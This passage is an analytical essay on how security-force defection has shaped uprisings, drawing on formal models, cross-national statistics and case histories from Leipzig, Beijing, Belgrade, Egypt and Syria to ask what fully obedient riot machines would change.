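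Police and soldiers can have thresholds for refusal too. Suppose one of the ten units refuses unprompted, a second refuses once one other has, a third once two others have, and so on up to the tenth. With no machines, all ten refuse. If a machine replaces one unit at random, refusal stops spreading at that unit's place in the sequence. The operation succeeds if no more than three units refuse, which happens 40 per cent of the time with one machine and 98 per cent of the time with five placed at random. Five machines added nothing when the human units acted as a block, but here even one makes a large difference. The benefit to the government depends heavily on how refusal spreads, which would be very hard to measure before a crisis.

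### The hope that the police will refuse

Tyson and Smith (2018), in *Dual-Layered Coordination and Political Instability*, put the two groups into one model. Opponents choose whether to rebel, and the regime's supporters choose whether to stand by it or desert. The regime survives if

W + L × E > R

R is the share of opponents who rebel, and E is the share of supporters who stand by the regime. L is the weight of supporters relative to opponents, and W is the regime's strength without its supporters. If W is 0.1 and L is 0.4, a rebellion by just over 10 per cent of opponents brings down the regime when every supporter deserts. If every supporter stays, the regime survives any rebellion by less than 50 per cent of opponents.

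Neither group knows what the other will do. A supporter stays only if she thinks the regime is likely enough to survive, and an opponent rebels only if he thinks it is likely enough to fall. Expecting a collapse can therefore help cause one, because supporters who expect it desert, which weakens the regime and encourages more opponents to rebel. If machines do the supporters' work, E stays at 1 whatever anyone believes. The regime can still fall, but half the opponents must now rebel to bring it down, and rumours of desertion cannot lower that number.

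Protesters would consider whether the police might refuse orders. A nurse, for example, might march only if she thinks the movement has at least a 30 per cent chance of success. She thinks the police are as likely to refuse an order to shoot as to obey it. She gives the movement a 70 per cent chance if they refuse and 10 per cent if they obey. That averages 40 per cent, so she marches. If she learns that the police are now machines and is certain they will obey, her estimate drops to 10 per cent and she stays at home, though she dislikes the government as much as before. Her neighbours make the same calculation, so the crowd shrinks and the chance of success falls below 10 per cent.

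Chin and colleagues describe the same mechanism for personalised security forces. People fear for their own safety and expect fear to keep others away, which makes the protest less likely to succeed. This can happen without an officer firing a shot, so a government might get much of the benefit of riot machines just by displaying them.

The Tyson and Smith model also offers some support for Roff's prediction that rulers with autonomous weapons would stop buying loyalty. In the model, the ruler prefers to punish opponents when supporters carry little weight compared with opponents, and to reward supporters when they carry a lot. Machines that replaced supporters would lower L and raise W, which should push her towards punishment. This is an extension of the model, because the paper does not discuss replacing supporters with machines.

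*The Punisher's Dilemma* (de Mesquita, Myatt and colleagues, 2023) models a government that has to pay to carry out repression. The more it has to pay, the less willing it is to punish a large crowd, and people who foresee this may be more likely to join one. Harsher punishments can therefore sometimes increase participation. Machines that made repression cheap would weaken this effect, because protesters could no longer assume that a large crowd was too expensive to punish.

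An authority's reaction speed may matter more than its budget in deterring protest. In *On the Power of Reaction Time in Deterring Collective Actions* (Jehiel and Leduc, 2025), people get the chance to act at separate random times, and an authority can punish them at random times of its own. People manage to coordinate if the authority reacts slowly, but under certain conditions an authority that is quick enough relative to them can deter them however small its budget. A drone stationed on a rooftop can probably reach the first ten protesters sooner than a van full of officers, so a small fleet might prevent a protest that a large police force would arrive too late to stop.

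Once a crowd has formed, its size protects the people in it. If 200 drones can each hit one person in an afternoon, they can hurt half of a crowd of 400 but only one in 200 people in a crowd of 40,000. In a later model by Jehiel and Leduc (2026), the government prefers to wait for as long as the threat of punishment still works. When activists cannot see clearly how many others have joined, it may wait even longer to keep the size of the protest obscure, and the crowd can then grow past the point where punishment deters anyone. Obedient machines would not prevent that mistake, because it results from the government giving the order too late rather than from anyone disobeying it.

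### Models without anyone to refuse

*Strategic Analysis of Dissent and Self-Censorship* (Daymude, Axelrod and Forrest, 2025) comes close to modelling automated repression, although it is mainly about surveillance and online speech. In the model, a single authority watches a population and punishes dissent directly, without police. The authority sets how much dissent it tolerates, how much it can see and how severely it punishes. Each person has a desired level of dissent and a degree of boldness, and chooses how much dissent to express.

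Daymude and colleagues prove that the authority in their model can always silence everyone if it tolerates no dissent, detects all of it and threatens a punishment severe enough to make even the boldest person give in. Since everyone obeys, it never has to punish anyone. But the proof assumes that people fully believe the threat and do not act together. The model therefore leaves out the safety people feel when thousands of others are protesting, which drives Granovetter's crowds.

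An authority that has to find its policy by trial and error has a harder time suppressing dissent. In one simulation with 100,000 people, it began with low tolerance but lacked the surveillance and severity to enforce it. Punishing nearly everyone would have been too great a burden, so it gradually became more tolerant until it allowed all dissent. It then tightened its limits a little at a time while raising surveillance and punishment, which led to a cascade of self-censorship. How likely the authority is to reach full suppression, and how fast, depends heavily on whether people will endure punishment early on, because their defiance can make harsher policies too burdensome to adopt. If machines removed most of the burden of punishing people, early defiance would lose much of that power.

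All these calculations assume that the machines obey. Setting E to 1, or writing "always obeys" beside five of the ten units, does not show that an engineer could build such a machine, and it leaves out the ruler's own reasons for holding back. Slantchev and Matush (2016), in *The Authoritarian Wager*, start from the puzzle that some governments stopped repressing even though their forces were well funded and reliable. Police refusal therefore cannot be the only restraint. In the published version of their model, Slantchev and Matush (2019) find that moderate changes in a state's capacity to repress can cause drastic reversals of policy, so a government that tolerates protests might begin crushing them after buying relatively few machines.

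A ruler may also misjudge the danger. Gehlbach, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Is there really a dictator's dilemma?*, model a ruler who can mobilise his forces against a threat that does not exist or fail to mobilise against one that does. Machines that obey perfectly would follow the ruler's orders in either case. Human commanders sometimes correct the first mistake by reporting that the crowd is small and harmless.

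Finally, the nurse stays at home because of what she believes about the machines, whether or not she is right. A government could frighten her by parading robots that would break down in heavy rain. That fear could also disappear in an afternoon if people across the country watched a video of a robot stuck on a kerb while the crowd walked past.

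## Statistical studies of uprisings and security force defection

Formal models show only how disobedience by security forces might decide an uprising. To try to find out how often it has, political scientists have listed past uprisings, recorded which ones succeeded and whether the security forces defected, and looked for patterns. At best, the results show how much protesters have gained from disobedience, and so roughly what they would lose if machines ended it.

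### How much defection helps protesters

Stephan and Chenoweth (2008), in *Why Civil Resistance Works*, compiled the best-known list of uprisings, which covers 323 violent and nonviolent campaigns between 1900 and 2006. Nearly all of them tried to bring down a government, end a foreign occupation or break away from a state. Stephan and Chenoweth counted a campaign as successful if it reached its stated goal within two years of ending and had a discernible effect on the outcome. Nonviolent campaigns succeeded 53 per cent of the time and violent ones 26 per cent. Their book of the same title (Chenoweth and Stephan 2011) describes nonviolent campaigns as more than twice as effective as violent ones.

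The true success rate is probably lower. Stephan and Chenoweth compiled their list of nonviolent campaigns from published research and asked experts which ones they had missed, so it leaves out movements that police crushed early. They call this the study's major limitation. Chin and colleagues used a broader list of 327 mainly nonviolent uprisings from 1945 to 2013. The opposition won 46 per cent of these, against 27 per cent of violent insurgencies, a smaller gap than Stephan and Chenoweth found. The missing failures are a particular problem when studying police robots and riot-control drones, because if a machine breaks up the first gathering of fifty people, no campaign forms for researchers to count.

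Stephan and Chenoweth recorded a defection only when the security forces' execution of orders broke down on a large scale. They then used regression to estimate the effect of defection while holding constant other factors, such as the campaign's length and how democratic the government was. Among campaigns that governments met with violence, defection more than quadrupled the chances of success. "Chances" in this kind of regression usually means odds, and quadrupling the odds would raise a 25 per cent probability of success (odds of 1 to 3) to about 57 per cent (odds of 4 to 3).

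Other estimates vary so much that the exact figure deserves little trust. *The decline in success of nonviolent conflicts* (Holmberg, 2023), a graduate student's article, cites the 2008 study for a forty-six-fold increase. Holmberg's own regression gives roughly a tenfold increase in the odds for 1945 to 1999, based on only 166 observations. For 2000 to 2013, with only 84 observations, it gives about a threefold increase, which is statistically indistinguishable from no effect.

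Timing is a harder problem, because defection may result from a campaign's success as well as cause it. Stephan and Chenoweth counted defections up to the end of a campaign, so a colonel who changed sides on the morning the president fled would count as a defector, though he made no difference. They also recorded each campaign only in its peak year, so they could not trace the order of events, and they accept that this limits them to tentative claims about causes.

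Large-scale defections occurred in about 52 per cent of the successful nonviolent campaigns. Since 53 per cent of nonviolent campaigns succeeded, about 28 of every 100 succeeded with defection, 25 succeeded without it and 47 fell short of full success. If machines had prevented every defection, and all 28 had failed as a result, the success rate would have dropped to 25 per cent, about the same as for violent campaigns. This calculation is crude because some of the 28 would have won anyway, and some of the 25 may have won because the ruler gave in for fear of a mutiny, a fear that machines would have reduced.

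### Shirking, criticism and changing sides

Researchers disagree about whether nonviolence encourages defection. Stephan and Chenoweth expected it to, because soldiers have less to fear from joining people who are not trying to kill them, but they found no significant effect. Gates, Dahl and Nygård (2016), in *Standing Idly by during the Revolution*, concluded that nonviolent tactics are much more likely than violent ones to lead to defection, which they defined to include shirking.

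Dahl, Rivera Celestino and Gates (2025), in *Disaggregating Defection*, argue that earlier studies got mixed results partly because they combined different kinds of disloyalty. Analysing each kind separately, they found that nonviolent campaigns make security forces more likely to shirk, to criticise the regime or voice support for the opposition, and to withdraw their support from the regime, while violent campaigns make desertion and side-switching more likely. They explain that repressing people, fighting and leaving the force have different consequences in the two situations. A conscript facing a crowd of students can stand still and go home at the end of his shift. If rebels are shooting at him, standing still may get him killed, so he has more reason to desert.

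Unarmed protesters therefore tend to benefit from disobedience that stops short of changing sides, such as shirking and public criticism. Riot-control machines would most directly remove shirking. They would affect criticism less, since a general could still denounce the president on television while drones policed the protest. Statistics that count only soldiers who changed sides probably underestimate how much nonviolent movements have relied on disobedience.

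*Security force disloyalty in nonviolent and violent campaigns, 1970–2013* (Dahl, Rivera Celestino and colleagues, 2026) has since presented a dataset that should let other researchers check these results, though the data end before most of the uprisings in which police have used drones.

### Armies called in to save a ruler

In *Mass Protests and the Military*, Croissant, Kuehn and Eschenauer (2018) studied what they call the "dictator's endgame", the point where a ruler's police have failed to contain a mostly peaceful uprising and he turns to the army. They found forty cases between 1946 and 2014 and recorded the army's initial response in each. A "loyalty shift" means that the army declined to use large-scale force, whether it stayed in its barracks or openly backed the protesters.

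| Army's initial response | Cases | Leader gone within a year | Democracy five years later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repression | 19 | 12 | 5 |
| Loyalty shift | 15 | 13 | 12 |
| Coup | 6 | 6 | 1 of the 5 with data |

Armies obeyed orders to shoot in nearly half of these cases, but most of the rulers they defended still fell within a year. The army's choice made more difference to whether the country was later a democracy. Four-fifths of the countries where the army declined to shoot were democracies five years later, compared with about a quarter of those where it fired.

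Croissant and colleagues also compared ways of keeping an army loyal. Rulers who had filled the army's leadership with people from their own ethnic group, sect or region got the crackdown they wanted in 11 of 17 cases. By subtraction, other rulers got it in 8 of 23. Setting up rival forces to watch the army worked less well, with crackdowns in 12 of 28 cases. Armies with troubling human rights records repressed protests in 14 of 25 cases, and other armies did so in 5 of 15, which fits the idea that officers who fear prosecution have more reason to save the ruler. Robots could repress protests without group loyalty or fear of prosecution.

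These are simple counts of a small number of cases, without the controls of a regression. Croissant and colleagues also excluded uprisings that police contained, and riot machines would mostly do police work. A ruler whose drones cleared the square in the first week would never reach the endgame, so the twelve rulers who fell after their armies opened fire are a poor guide to his chances.

### Specialised forces

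*Jumping on the Bandwagon* (Dworschak, 2020) reports the widely repeated result that a better-organised security force can cut the likelihood of defection from 76 per cent to 14 per cent. Dworschak studied 144 violent and nonviolent campaigns between 1981 and 2006, divided into 928 campaign-years. He counted a defection only when members of the security forces openly sided with the opposition.

Governments split their security forces for two reasons. Some want rival units to guard against a coup, which tends to leave soldiers resentful and poorly trained. Others want specialists, such as one force for foreign wars and another for riots. Dworschak calls the second practice differentiation and measures it with the index

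2√j + Σs²

where j is the number of separate ground forces and s is each force's share of all personnel. A country with one force scores 3. A country with five, one of which has 70 per cent of the personnel while the other four have 7.5 per cent each, scores almost exactly 5. For a country with a very low risk of a coup and typical values on everything else, his model predicts a 76 per cent chance of defection in a given campaign-year at a score of 3 and 14 per cent at a score of 5.

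That country's 76 per cent starting point is unusually high, since defection occurred in only 22 per cent of the campaign-years with data. The effect also depends heavily on coup risk. Dworschak's coefficients imply that moving from 3 to 5 cuts the odds of defection by about 95 per cent at the low coup risk he chose, but by only about two-thirds at average coup risk. As coup risk rises further, the effect disappears and then reverses, so that extra forces are associated with more defection. The model had to estimate whether defection occurred in 336 of the 928 campaign-years because no record existed, though Dworschak reports that the result held without these estimates. India alone accounts for the highest differentiation scores, and leaving it out weakened the effect slightly.

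His explanation is that soldiers do not want to be on the losing side. Well-trained specialists expect to beat the uprising, so they stay, while soldiers who feel overwhelmed join the winners. He did not measure what soldiers expected, but if he is right, riot machines could make the remaining human forces more obedient by making the government look stronger. In the ten-unit example, adding a sixth machine similarly led the four human units to obey. Peace Science Digest's *Does Security Force Fragmentation Make Defections More or Less Likely?* adds that soldiers can misjudge who is winning and may mistake a successful crackdown for the defeat of a movement. An impressive display of drones could mislead them in the same way.

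### Personalised forces as a stand-in for machines

No dataset includes a government whose forces were certain to obey. The closest thing is a ruler with personalised forces, whose members would lose a great deal if he fell. Chin and colleagues studied such forces in 279 dictatorships in 117 countries between 1946 and 2010. They scored each regime every year on five signs of personal control:

- the ruler has created a paramilitary force loyal to himself
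- he controls the security apparatus directly
- he decides who gets high military office
- he has purged officers for disloyalty
- he promotes officers for loyalty

They combined the five into one score, measured as of 1 January so that protests later in the year could not affect it. They report results for an increase of one standard deviation in this score, which is a moderately large change.

Such an increase lowers the chance that a major nonviolent uprising will begin in a given year by 1.4 to 1.8 percentage points. Uprisings began in only 3.8 per cent of the years of dictatorship studied, so the rate would fall to between 2.0 and 2.4 per cent. If machines discouraged people about as much as loyal guards have, a government that bought them might face a little over half as many uprisings as it otherwise would.

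When people rose up anyway, personalised forces were more violent. Chin and colleagues compared repression in the first year of 181 uprisings with its level in the three years before, and found that regimes with more personalised forces increased it more. The difference was large in the first year but had shrunk to roughly zero by the fifth. Just over half of the uprisings lasted only one year, so most ended while the difference was still large.

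The third result is that a one-standard-deviation increase in personalisation lowers the yearly chance of a democratic transition by 2.2 to 2.3 percentage points in the main models. Taken literally, this is impossible for an average regime, because the chance was only about 2 per cent to begin with. Other versions of the analysis give reductions of just under 1 point and of 1.4 points, which are easier to believe and would still remove about half or more of the chance of a transition. Because the analysis covers all years, including those without an uprising, it cannot separate uprisings that loyal forces defeated from uprisings that never began.

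Loyal forces could reduce protest in two ways, and Chin and colleagues did not measure them separately. One is day-to-day repression, in which agents break up small groups before they can grow. In Turkmenistan, for example, the authorities dispersed protests of a few hundred people in July 1995, and the security forces later drove many dissidents into exile. The other is the fear that keeps people away from large protests. Riot machines would cause plenty of fear, but they would be less useful for day-to-day repression, which relies on informers, interrogations and knowledge of people's personal connections. Part of the drop in uprisings may therefore come from work these machines could not do.

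Personalised security forces seem to prevent uprisings, but Chin and colleagues found that they are more likely to suffer defections when one occurs. A ruler who gives money and promotions to his favourites passes over other officers, who then have little to lose if he falls. Dahl (2016), in *Military Defection*, similarly found more defection in regimes that had used a broad set of measures against coups. This helps to explain why a dictatorship that looks stable can collapse within weeks.

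Drones feel no resentment when others are promoted. If obedience is what matters, machines should deter protests at least as well as personalised forces do and be much more reliable during them, so estimates from personalised forces would be too low for machines. But an army that loses its budget to a drone unit might react like any other sidelined force. A ruler who automated the riot police and neglected the rest of the security forces could recreate the split, this time between humans and machines.

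Riot machines and human forces may also differ in how much skill they need. Rulers who promote officers for loyalty often end up with incompetent ones. Chin and colleagues think this incompetence matters little against unarmed crowds, where willingness to shoot counts for more than skill. They quote a mercenary from Libya who found that killing a few people at the front made everyone else run. Riot machines would also use force when ordered, but they may need more skill to clear a crowd than a man with a rifle does.

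Personalisation may also be a sign of a ruler's strength rather than a cause of it. A dictator who can purge his generals and survive is probably secure already, and people may stay at home for that reason. Chin and colleagues' results held when they compared each regime with itself over time, tested 40 additional control variables and used a method designed to separate the effect of personalisation from the ruler's own strategy. But another political scientist, Grundholm, contradicts them, arguing that protests are more likely to oust personalist dictators than others. In Croissant and colleagues' endgames, armies repressed protests in only 3 of 12 personalist regimes, compared with 9 of 12 military ones. The disagreement may arise partly because a regime built around one man does not necessarily have a security force built around him.

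Chin and colleagues also found no sign that personalised forces protect a regime against coups or armed rebellions. If anything, their estimates suggest that such forces make a regime more likely to collapse in these ways. A ruler could therefore become safer from crowds without becoming safer overall. The same could happen if he gave an ambitious general control of a drone fleet.

### The fall in success since 2010

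The success rate of nonviolent campaigns peaked at 65 per cent in the 1990s and fell to 34 per cent from 2010 onwards, according to figures from Chenoweth's later work, which Holmberg summarises. This decline happened while human police were still suppressing the campaigns.

Chenoweth considers seven explanations. She is unconvinced by the three that concern conditions outside the movements: that the surviving regimes are tougher, that governments have learned to infiltrate and divide movements, and that the United States has retreated from promoting democracy. Regimes in Russia, Iran, Belarus, Turkey and Venezuela have outlasted repeated challenges, but Mubarak's Egypt and Bashir's Sudan also seemed stable until they fell.

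She puts more weight on changes in the movements. Their peak participation has fallen from an average of 2.7 per cent of the population in the 1990s to 1.3 per cent since 2010. They rely too much on street demonstrations, which are easier to arrange than strikes. They organise through social media, which helps them gather a crowd quickly but does little to build their capacity to plan or negotiate, and also helps the police identify leaders. They also tolerate a violent fringe more often, which gives governments an excuse for repression.

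Holmberg tested parts of this account by comparing nonviolent campaigns from 1945 to 1999 with those from 2000 to 2013. Average participation fell from about 580,000 people to 155,000. Security forces defected in 24.9 per cent of campaign-years in the earlier period and 13.5 per cent in the later one. The share of campaign-years in which repression led to more mobilisation fell from 61 to 39 per cent. But nonviolent discipline improved slightly, which goes against the idea that violent fringes are to blame. His data stop in 2013. Some of his regression estimates for the later period are implausible, including one that multiplies the odds of success by more than 10,000, so the averages are more informative than the regressions.

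Defection thus became rarer without robots. Smaller crowds may be part of the reason, since soldiers who want to join the winning side have less reason to defect when the government faces only a few thousand people. Governments may also have become better at choosing and monitoring their troops. In either case, because troops now defect less often, protesters may have less to lose from riot machines than they would have had in the 1980s, but the machines would reinforce a trend that already favours governments.

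### Campaigns that won without defection

Large-scale defection occurred in 52 per cent of successful nonviolent campaigns, so 48 per cent succeeded without it. This could reassure people who may have to protest against machines, but that depends on what counts as defection. Stephan and Chenoweth cite many of the European revolutions of 1989 as cases where civilians or officials may have changed their loyalty without the security forces defecting. Croissant and colleagues count two of those revolutions, in Czechoslovakia and East Germany, as loyalty shifts because the armies stayed in their barracks.

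Croissant and colleagues' definition is more useful for assessing what machines would change. A ruler cannot use an army that stays in its barracks, even if no soldier joins the crowd, but he could still send out drones. Some of the victories "without defection" were therefore won against governments that did not have willing forces. Campaigns that beat a fully obedient force must make up less than 48 per cent of the successes, but nobody knows how much less.

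The twelve rulers who fell within a year of their armies opening fire are a more direct test. In Poland in 1970, the army and police put down an uprising of shipyard workers, but the party leader's colleagues soon removed him anyway. In Thailand, soldiers fired on crowds in 1973 and 1992, and both times the king intervened and the ruler stepped down. Machines would not have saved these men, because the threat to them came from other powerful people. But Croissant and colleagues recorded only an army's initial response, so the twelve include some rulers who later lost their soldiers' support. Venezuela's dictator fled in 1958 after mutinies followed the crackdown, and a drone fleet might well have helped him. In Libya in 2011, NATO's intervention supplied the force that defeated the regime.

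Foreign help can give a campaign leverage that does not depend on the police. Stephan and Chenoweth found that material support from another state more than tripled a campaign's chances against a repressive government, though international sanctions made no difference. This result combines violent and nonviolent campaigns, and weapons for rebels may account for much of it. Officials may also put pressure on the state. In Holmberg's data, senior civilian leaders broke with the state in 26 per cent of campaign-years before 2000 and 22 per cent afterwards, a much smaller fall than for the security forces. His regressions showed no clear effect of these breaks on success, but with so few observations he could easily have missed one.

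### Strikes and other noncooperation

Strikes and boycotts are the most obvious way to put pressure on a government whose riot squads never refuse an order, but there is very little statistical evidence about them. Stephan and Chenoweth studied whole campaigns because data on individual events are hard to collect, so a general strike and a month of marches can both appear in their list as "nonviolent". Holmberg wanted to test whether an overreliance on demonstrations had caused the decline in success, but he could not find data on protest methods that went back far enough. Croissant and colleagues and Dworschak do not fill the gap because they also used versions of Stephan and Chenoweth's list.

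The case for strikes therefore rests mainly on reasoning. Chenoweth argues that general strikes and mass civil disobedience take more planning than demonstrations but disrupt the economy and the state much more. The sociologist Kurt Schock, whose framework Holmberg uses, notes that movements under repression can switch from methods that gather people in one place, such as marches, to methods that disperse them, such as boycotts. Switching should work particularly well against riot-control robots and drones, which need a crowd to act on.

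Strikes can also turn employers against a government. Stephan and Chenoweth cite the political scientist Elisabeth Wood, who found in her book on South Africa and El Salvador that economic elites were important to how campaigns unfolded. A mine owner who loses money every day of a strike has a reason to press for a settlement, even if the riot police obey every order.

But a government can still try to break a strike by arresting the organisers, threatening their families or sending troops to run the trains. Riot drones cannot replace the detectives, jailers and train drivers it needs for this. To find out how much power strikes have by themselves, researchers would have to compare strikes with demonstrations in countries where the security forces stayed loyal throughout. They would need to know what protesters did each week and whether soldiers were quietly shirking, which is much harder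 to reconstruct than whether a president fell.

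## Case histories of orders to suppress crowds

Statistical studies record whether security forces defected, but seldom who refused or where in the chain of command an order stopped. Case histories can trace a single order from the ruler to the street. They cannot show how often refusal decides an uprising, because the best-documented cases are the famous ones, and few historians write about routine cases in which police cleared a square as ordered.

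A commander can refuse to lead an operation, a whole unit can stay away or change sides, and individuals can shirk. Eschenauer-Engler (2023), in *The Military and Autocratic Regime Crises*, objects that most quantitative research treats a country's military as a single actor. Coup leaders, for example, differ in rank. In 1969, a little-known captain, Muammar Gaddafi, led a coup in Libya, while the three chiefs of staff led one in Brazil. Rank also matters for riot machines, which would replace the officers who face a crowd but not the generals.

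### Leipzig, October 1989

On 7 October 1989, police in the East German city of Leipzig broke up a crowd that at times exceeded 4,000 people. The police used batons, dogs and, for the first time, a water cannon, according to *October 7, 1989*, an account by the museum Runde Ecke Leipzig. Two days later, Leipzig police let a much larger march pass.

For 9 October, the party leader, Erich Honecker, told regional party secretaries to prevent further "riots" from the outset, according to the historian Hertle, in *Mit polizeilichen Mitteln ist dieser Erscheinung nicht mehr zu begegnen*. Leipzig's police chief, Gerhard Straßenburg, had about 8,000 people, including police, soldiers, secret police and part-time militias of factory workers. If they could not stop a march from forming, they were to split it up, surround the smaller groups and arrest the ringleaders. The authorities openly threatened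 to use firearms, but the plan Hertle describes did not include an order to open fire.

The police had expected up to 50,000 demonstrators, and more than 70,000 came. At 6.35 p.m. Straßenburg obtained the interior minister's decision that his forces should only defend themselves. Officials at the ministry in Berlin were watching live pictures without sound. They had already decided which way to push the crowd, but their chief of staff now saw no way to move so many people off the ring road. Helmut Hackenberg, the acting party chief in Leipzig, then ordered the forces to act only if attacked. He also phoned Egon Krenz, a member of the national leadership, to ask whether to break up the march at the main railway station as planned. By the time Krenz called back, the march had passed the station.

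Accounts differ about who deserves the credit. Runde Ecke Leipzig's *October 9, 1989* states that the acting party secretary revoked the order on his own because he could not reach Honecker by phone. Krenz's supporters credited Krenz, a claim the Los Angeles Times (1989) was already calling controversial that December. Once the evening had ended peacefully, every official involved had a reason to exaggerate his part.

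Many of the militiamen had decided not to serve before the march began. Only one of the battalions called up arrived at full strength, and five companies had between 40 and 58 per cent of their members. Hertle writes that half the militiamen had stayed at home or changed sides, but he gives more weight to the size of the crowd, which he thinks broke the security forces' will to stop the march.

Machines could have filled the gaps in the militia. Straßenburg and the minister called off the operation because their forces could not move 70,000 people. With machines that could, they could still have called it off, but not for that reason. The delay on the phone might also have ended differently. The march went on while Hackenberg waited for an answer. If he had already sent out fully autonomous machines with instructions to break up any march at the station, someone would have had to stop them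 in time.

### Beijing, May and June 1989

On 18 May 1989, General Xu Qinxian received an order to send about 15,000 armed soldiers into Beijing to enforce martial law against the protests centred on Tiananmen Square. Xu commanded the 38th Group Army, an elite force based outside the capital. He had left a Beijing hospital, where he was being treated for a kidney stone, to receive the order.

Xu Qinxian objected to the martial law order. In the transcript of his court martial, published by Human Rights in China as *The Case of Xu Qinxian Resisting the Martial Law Order* (2025), he explains that he wanted a political solution and thought the police could provide any force needed. He also worried that soldiers could not tell good people from bad in a crowd. He believed his army should carry out the order but was unwilling to take part himself. He passed the order on by telephone, so his refusal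 did not stop any soldiers from leaving for Beijing.

Xu's defiance was also less steady than popular accounts suggest. Torigian (2026), in *Obedience, Ambiguity, and Punishment*, recounts that the next day fellow officers persuaded him to lead the army after all. But Yang Shangkun, a senior leader of the Central Military Commission, had already decided to remove Xu. Xu later received a five-year prison sentence.

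Xu's motives are hard to establish because he described them differently to different people. He told a historian, "I'd rather be beheaded than be a criminal in the eyes of history" (Jacobs and Buckley, 2014, *Tales of Army Discord Show Tiananmen Square in a New Light*). In court he denied witnesses' claims that he had questioned the party's right to command the army. Xu and the prosecution both had good reason to slant their accounts of what he said. Torigian suspects that Xu did mention a role for the national legislature but did not deny the party's authority.

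Other soldiers came close to wavering because of their contact with residents, who blocked the roads when troops tried to enter the city on 20 May. Chen Guang, then a 17-year-old soldier, told Jacobs and Buckley that the crowd held up his convoy of 10,000 for three days. People brought the soldiers food, took them to toilets and argued with them the whole time. Their commanders feared for their loyalty and withdrew them, and the soldiers then spent about ten days in lectures on the danger from subversives.

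On 3 June they received new orders to retake the square "at any cost". By then the leadership had brought in about 200,000 troops from 14 of the country's 24 group armies, probably to prevent any one army or commander from dominating the capital, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Losses in Tiananmen Square*. Using so many armies also meant that the operation did not depend on any one of them. The New York Times' *The Secret Trial of the General Who Refused to Attack Tiananmen Square* (2025) describes how Xu's former army, under a new commander, shot bystanders as well as people who resisted. Estimates of civilian deaths range from hundreds to thousands.

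Xu Feng, commander of the 116th Division, evaded his orders that night by keeping his troops in the eastern suburbs and pretending that his radio had broken down. Li Xiaoming, who served under him, remembered hearing callers frantically asking where the division was. Because of Xu's deception, Li did not have to decide whether to shoot, but other units still took the square.

Some soldiers appear to have gone beyond their orders. Wang Yongli, who rode with the 38th, told Jacobs and Buckley that frightened and furious soldiers fired into the air at first and then into the crowd, although nobody told them to. Wu Renhua, a scholar who took part in the protests, said that the spoken permission to use live ammunition did not make clear where to aim. Machines strictly limited to warning shots might have killed fewer people, but leaders who wanted the square "at any cost" might not have set that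 limit.

Automation would have made the biggest difference on 20 May. Residents fed the soldiers and made them doubt their mission, and commanders needed ten days to restore the troops' loyalty. Drones could not have been won over this way, and they could have flown over the blocked roads. Xu Feng's trick would have failed if headquarters could see where his machines were. Xu Qinxian could still have refused to command the drones, but his superiors could have given the controls to someone else, as they gave his army to another general.

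### Belgrade, October 2000

In September 2000, Slobodan Milošević lost Yugoslavia's presidential election to Vojislav Koštunica and tried to falsify the result. The opposition called a rally outside the federal parliament in Belgrade for 5 October. Otpor, a youth resistance movement, had planned in case police were ordered to shoot. Binnendijk and Marovic (2006) write in *Power and persuasion* that Otpor aimed to bring at least a million people to the capital quickly and to make sure that the security forces would not obey such an order.

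Conscription helped because many soldiers were young men still in touch with friends and family. Otpor expected Milošević to tell the army that the protesters were agents of NATO, which had bombed the country the year before. It therefore condemned the bombing and invited reservists who had fought in Kosovo to speak at its rallies. About 800,000 people came to Belgrade on the day. Binnendijk and Marovic credit this strategy with preventing a major crackdown, but Marovic was prominent in Otpor and had an interest in that conclusion.

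According to one account, police "allegedly" received instructions to fire after tear gas had failed. Velimir Ilić, the opposition mayor of Čačak, who brought a long convoy to Belgrade, said in a speech four months later that the interior minister had ordered police to use their weapons (Wilson Center, *The October 5th Mass March on Belgrade*). Police instead fled the parliament building. Crawshaw (2000), in *The storming of Belgrade*, reported that officers who had been firing tear gas ran out of the back, threw away their helmets and joined the protests, though other forces used tear gas later.

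It is less clear why the police ran. On the Harvard Kennedy School podcast *Mightier Than the Sword*, the political scientist Erica Chenoweth recounts that many officers later said they thought they had seen someone they knew in the crowd, such as a neighbour, a child, or a man who sold them cheap liquor. In Chenoweth's account, they did not want to live among these people after shooting at them, and they could see that Milošević was finished. Ilić instead says the police ran because they had not expected so many people or such professional opponents. His convoy had bulldozers and more than 230 heavy trucks, its passengers carried rocks and sticks, and a police anti-terrorist unit had already changed sides. Both motives were probably at work, so their running does not necessarily mean they refused orders on principle.

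The army's role is just as unclear. Ilić said that Milošević asked the army to intervene, claiming that dozens of police officers had been killed. General Nebojša Pavković refused after two colonels from his staff, who were with the protesters in civilian clothes, told him that nobody had died. Binnendijk and Marovic, however, write that the opposition never established communication with the army's generals or received a guarantee that the army would stay out. The colonels may have been acting on their own, but that does not fit well with Ilić's claim that army leaders had also supplied weapons. Documents may not settle the question, because the head of the secret service kept his post for almost four months after Milošević fell and the service destroyed documents during that time, according to Insajder's *The fifth episode transcript*.

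One order that day was for a job that a drone could now do. Goran Radosavljević, a former head of the special police, said in Reuters' *On 5th anniversary of street protests that ousted Slobodan Milosevic* (2005) that he had orders to try dropping tear gas from a helicopter because police could not reach the area any other way. He thought it would be useless because everything was already over. He may have given this practical reason because it sounded better than either obedience or mutiny. Even so, the order required getting a helicopter over the square, and by then it was too late. A gas drone waiting on a nearby roof could have been there while the police still held the parliament.

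A machine would not have had the motive that Chenoweth describes, because it would not have recognised a neighbour or worried about living next door to him. The machine would not have feared the bulldozers either, though one could still have crushed it. If Ilić's account of Pavković's decision is right, Pavković would still have made it.

### Egypt and Syria in 2011

During the uprisings of 2011, the Egyptian army refused to save its president, while the Syrian army attacked protesters for its own.

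According to Chenoweth on the Harvard Kennedy School podcast, the Egyptian military refused President Hosni Mubarak's order to put down the 2011 uprising. It then removed him, which is why Croissant and colleagues classify the case as a coup. Chenoweth adds that the generals had their own interest in keeping the country stable, and their later conduct supports this view. In 2013 they overthrew Mubarak's elected successor, Mohamed Morsi, and weeks later security forces killed hundreds of Morsi's supporters in Cairo. The 2011 refusal was therefore more a decision about Mubarak than a general objection to shooting civilians.

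Replacing Egypt's conscripts with machines would have left this decision to the same generals, unless Mubarak could have commanded the machines without them.

In Syria, Bashar al-Assad sent elite units against protesters, and they obeyed. Many soldiers deserted later, and the country slid into a civil war in which parts of the military fought on different sides. Croissant and colleagues distinguish these desertions from a decision by the military as an institution. The difference mattered to the protesters because soldiers who deserted after their units had fired were too late to save the people already shot. The desertions did weaken Assad's army. Machines would not have deserted, so they might have helped him more in the war than in the first attacks on protesters.

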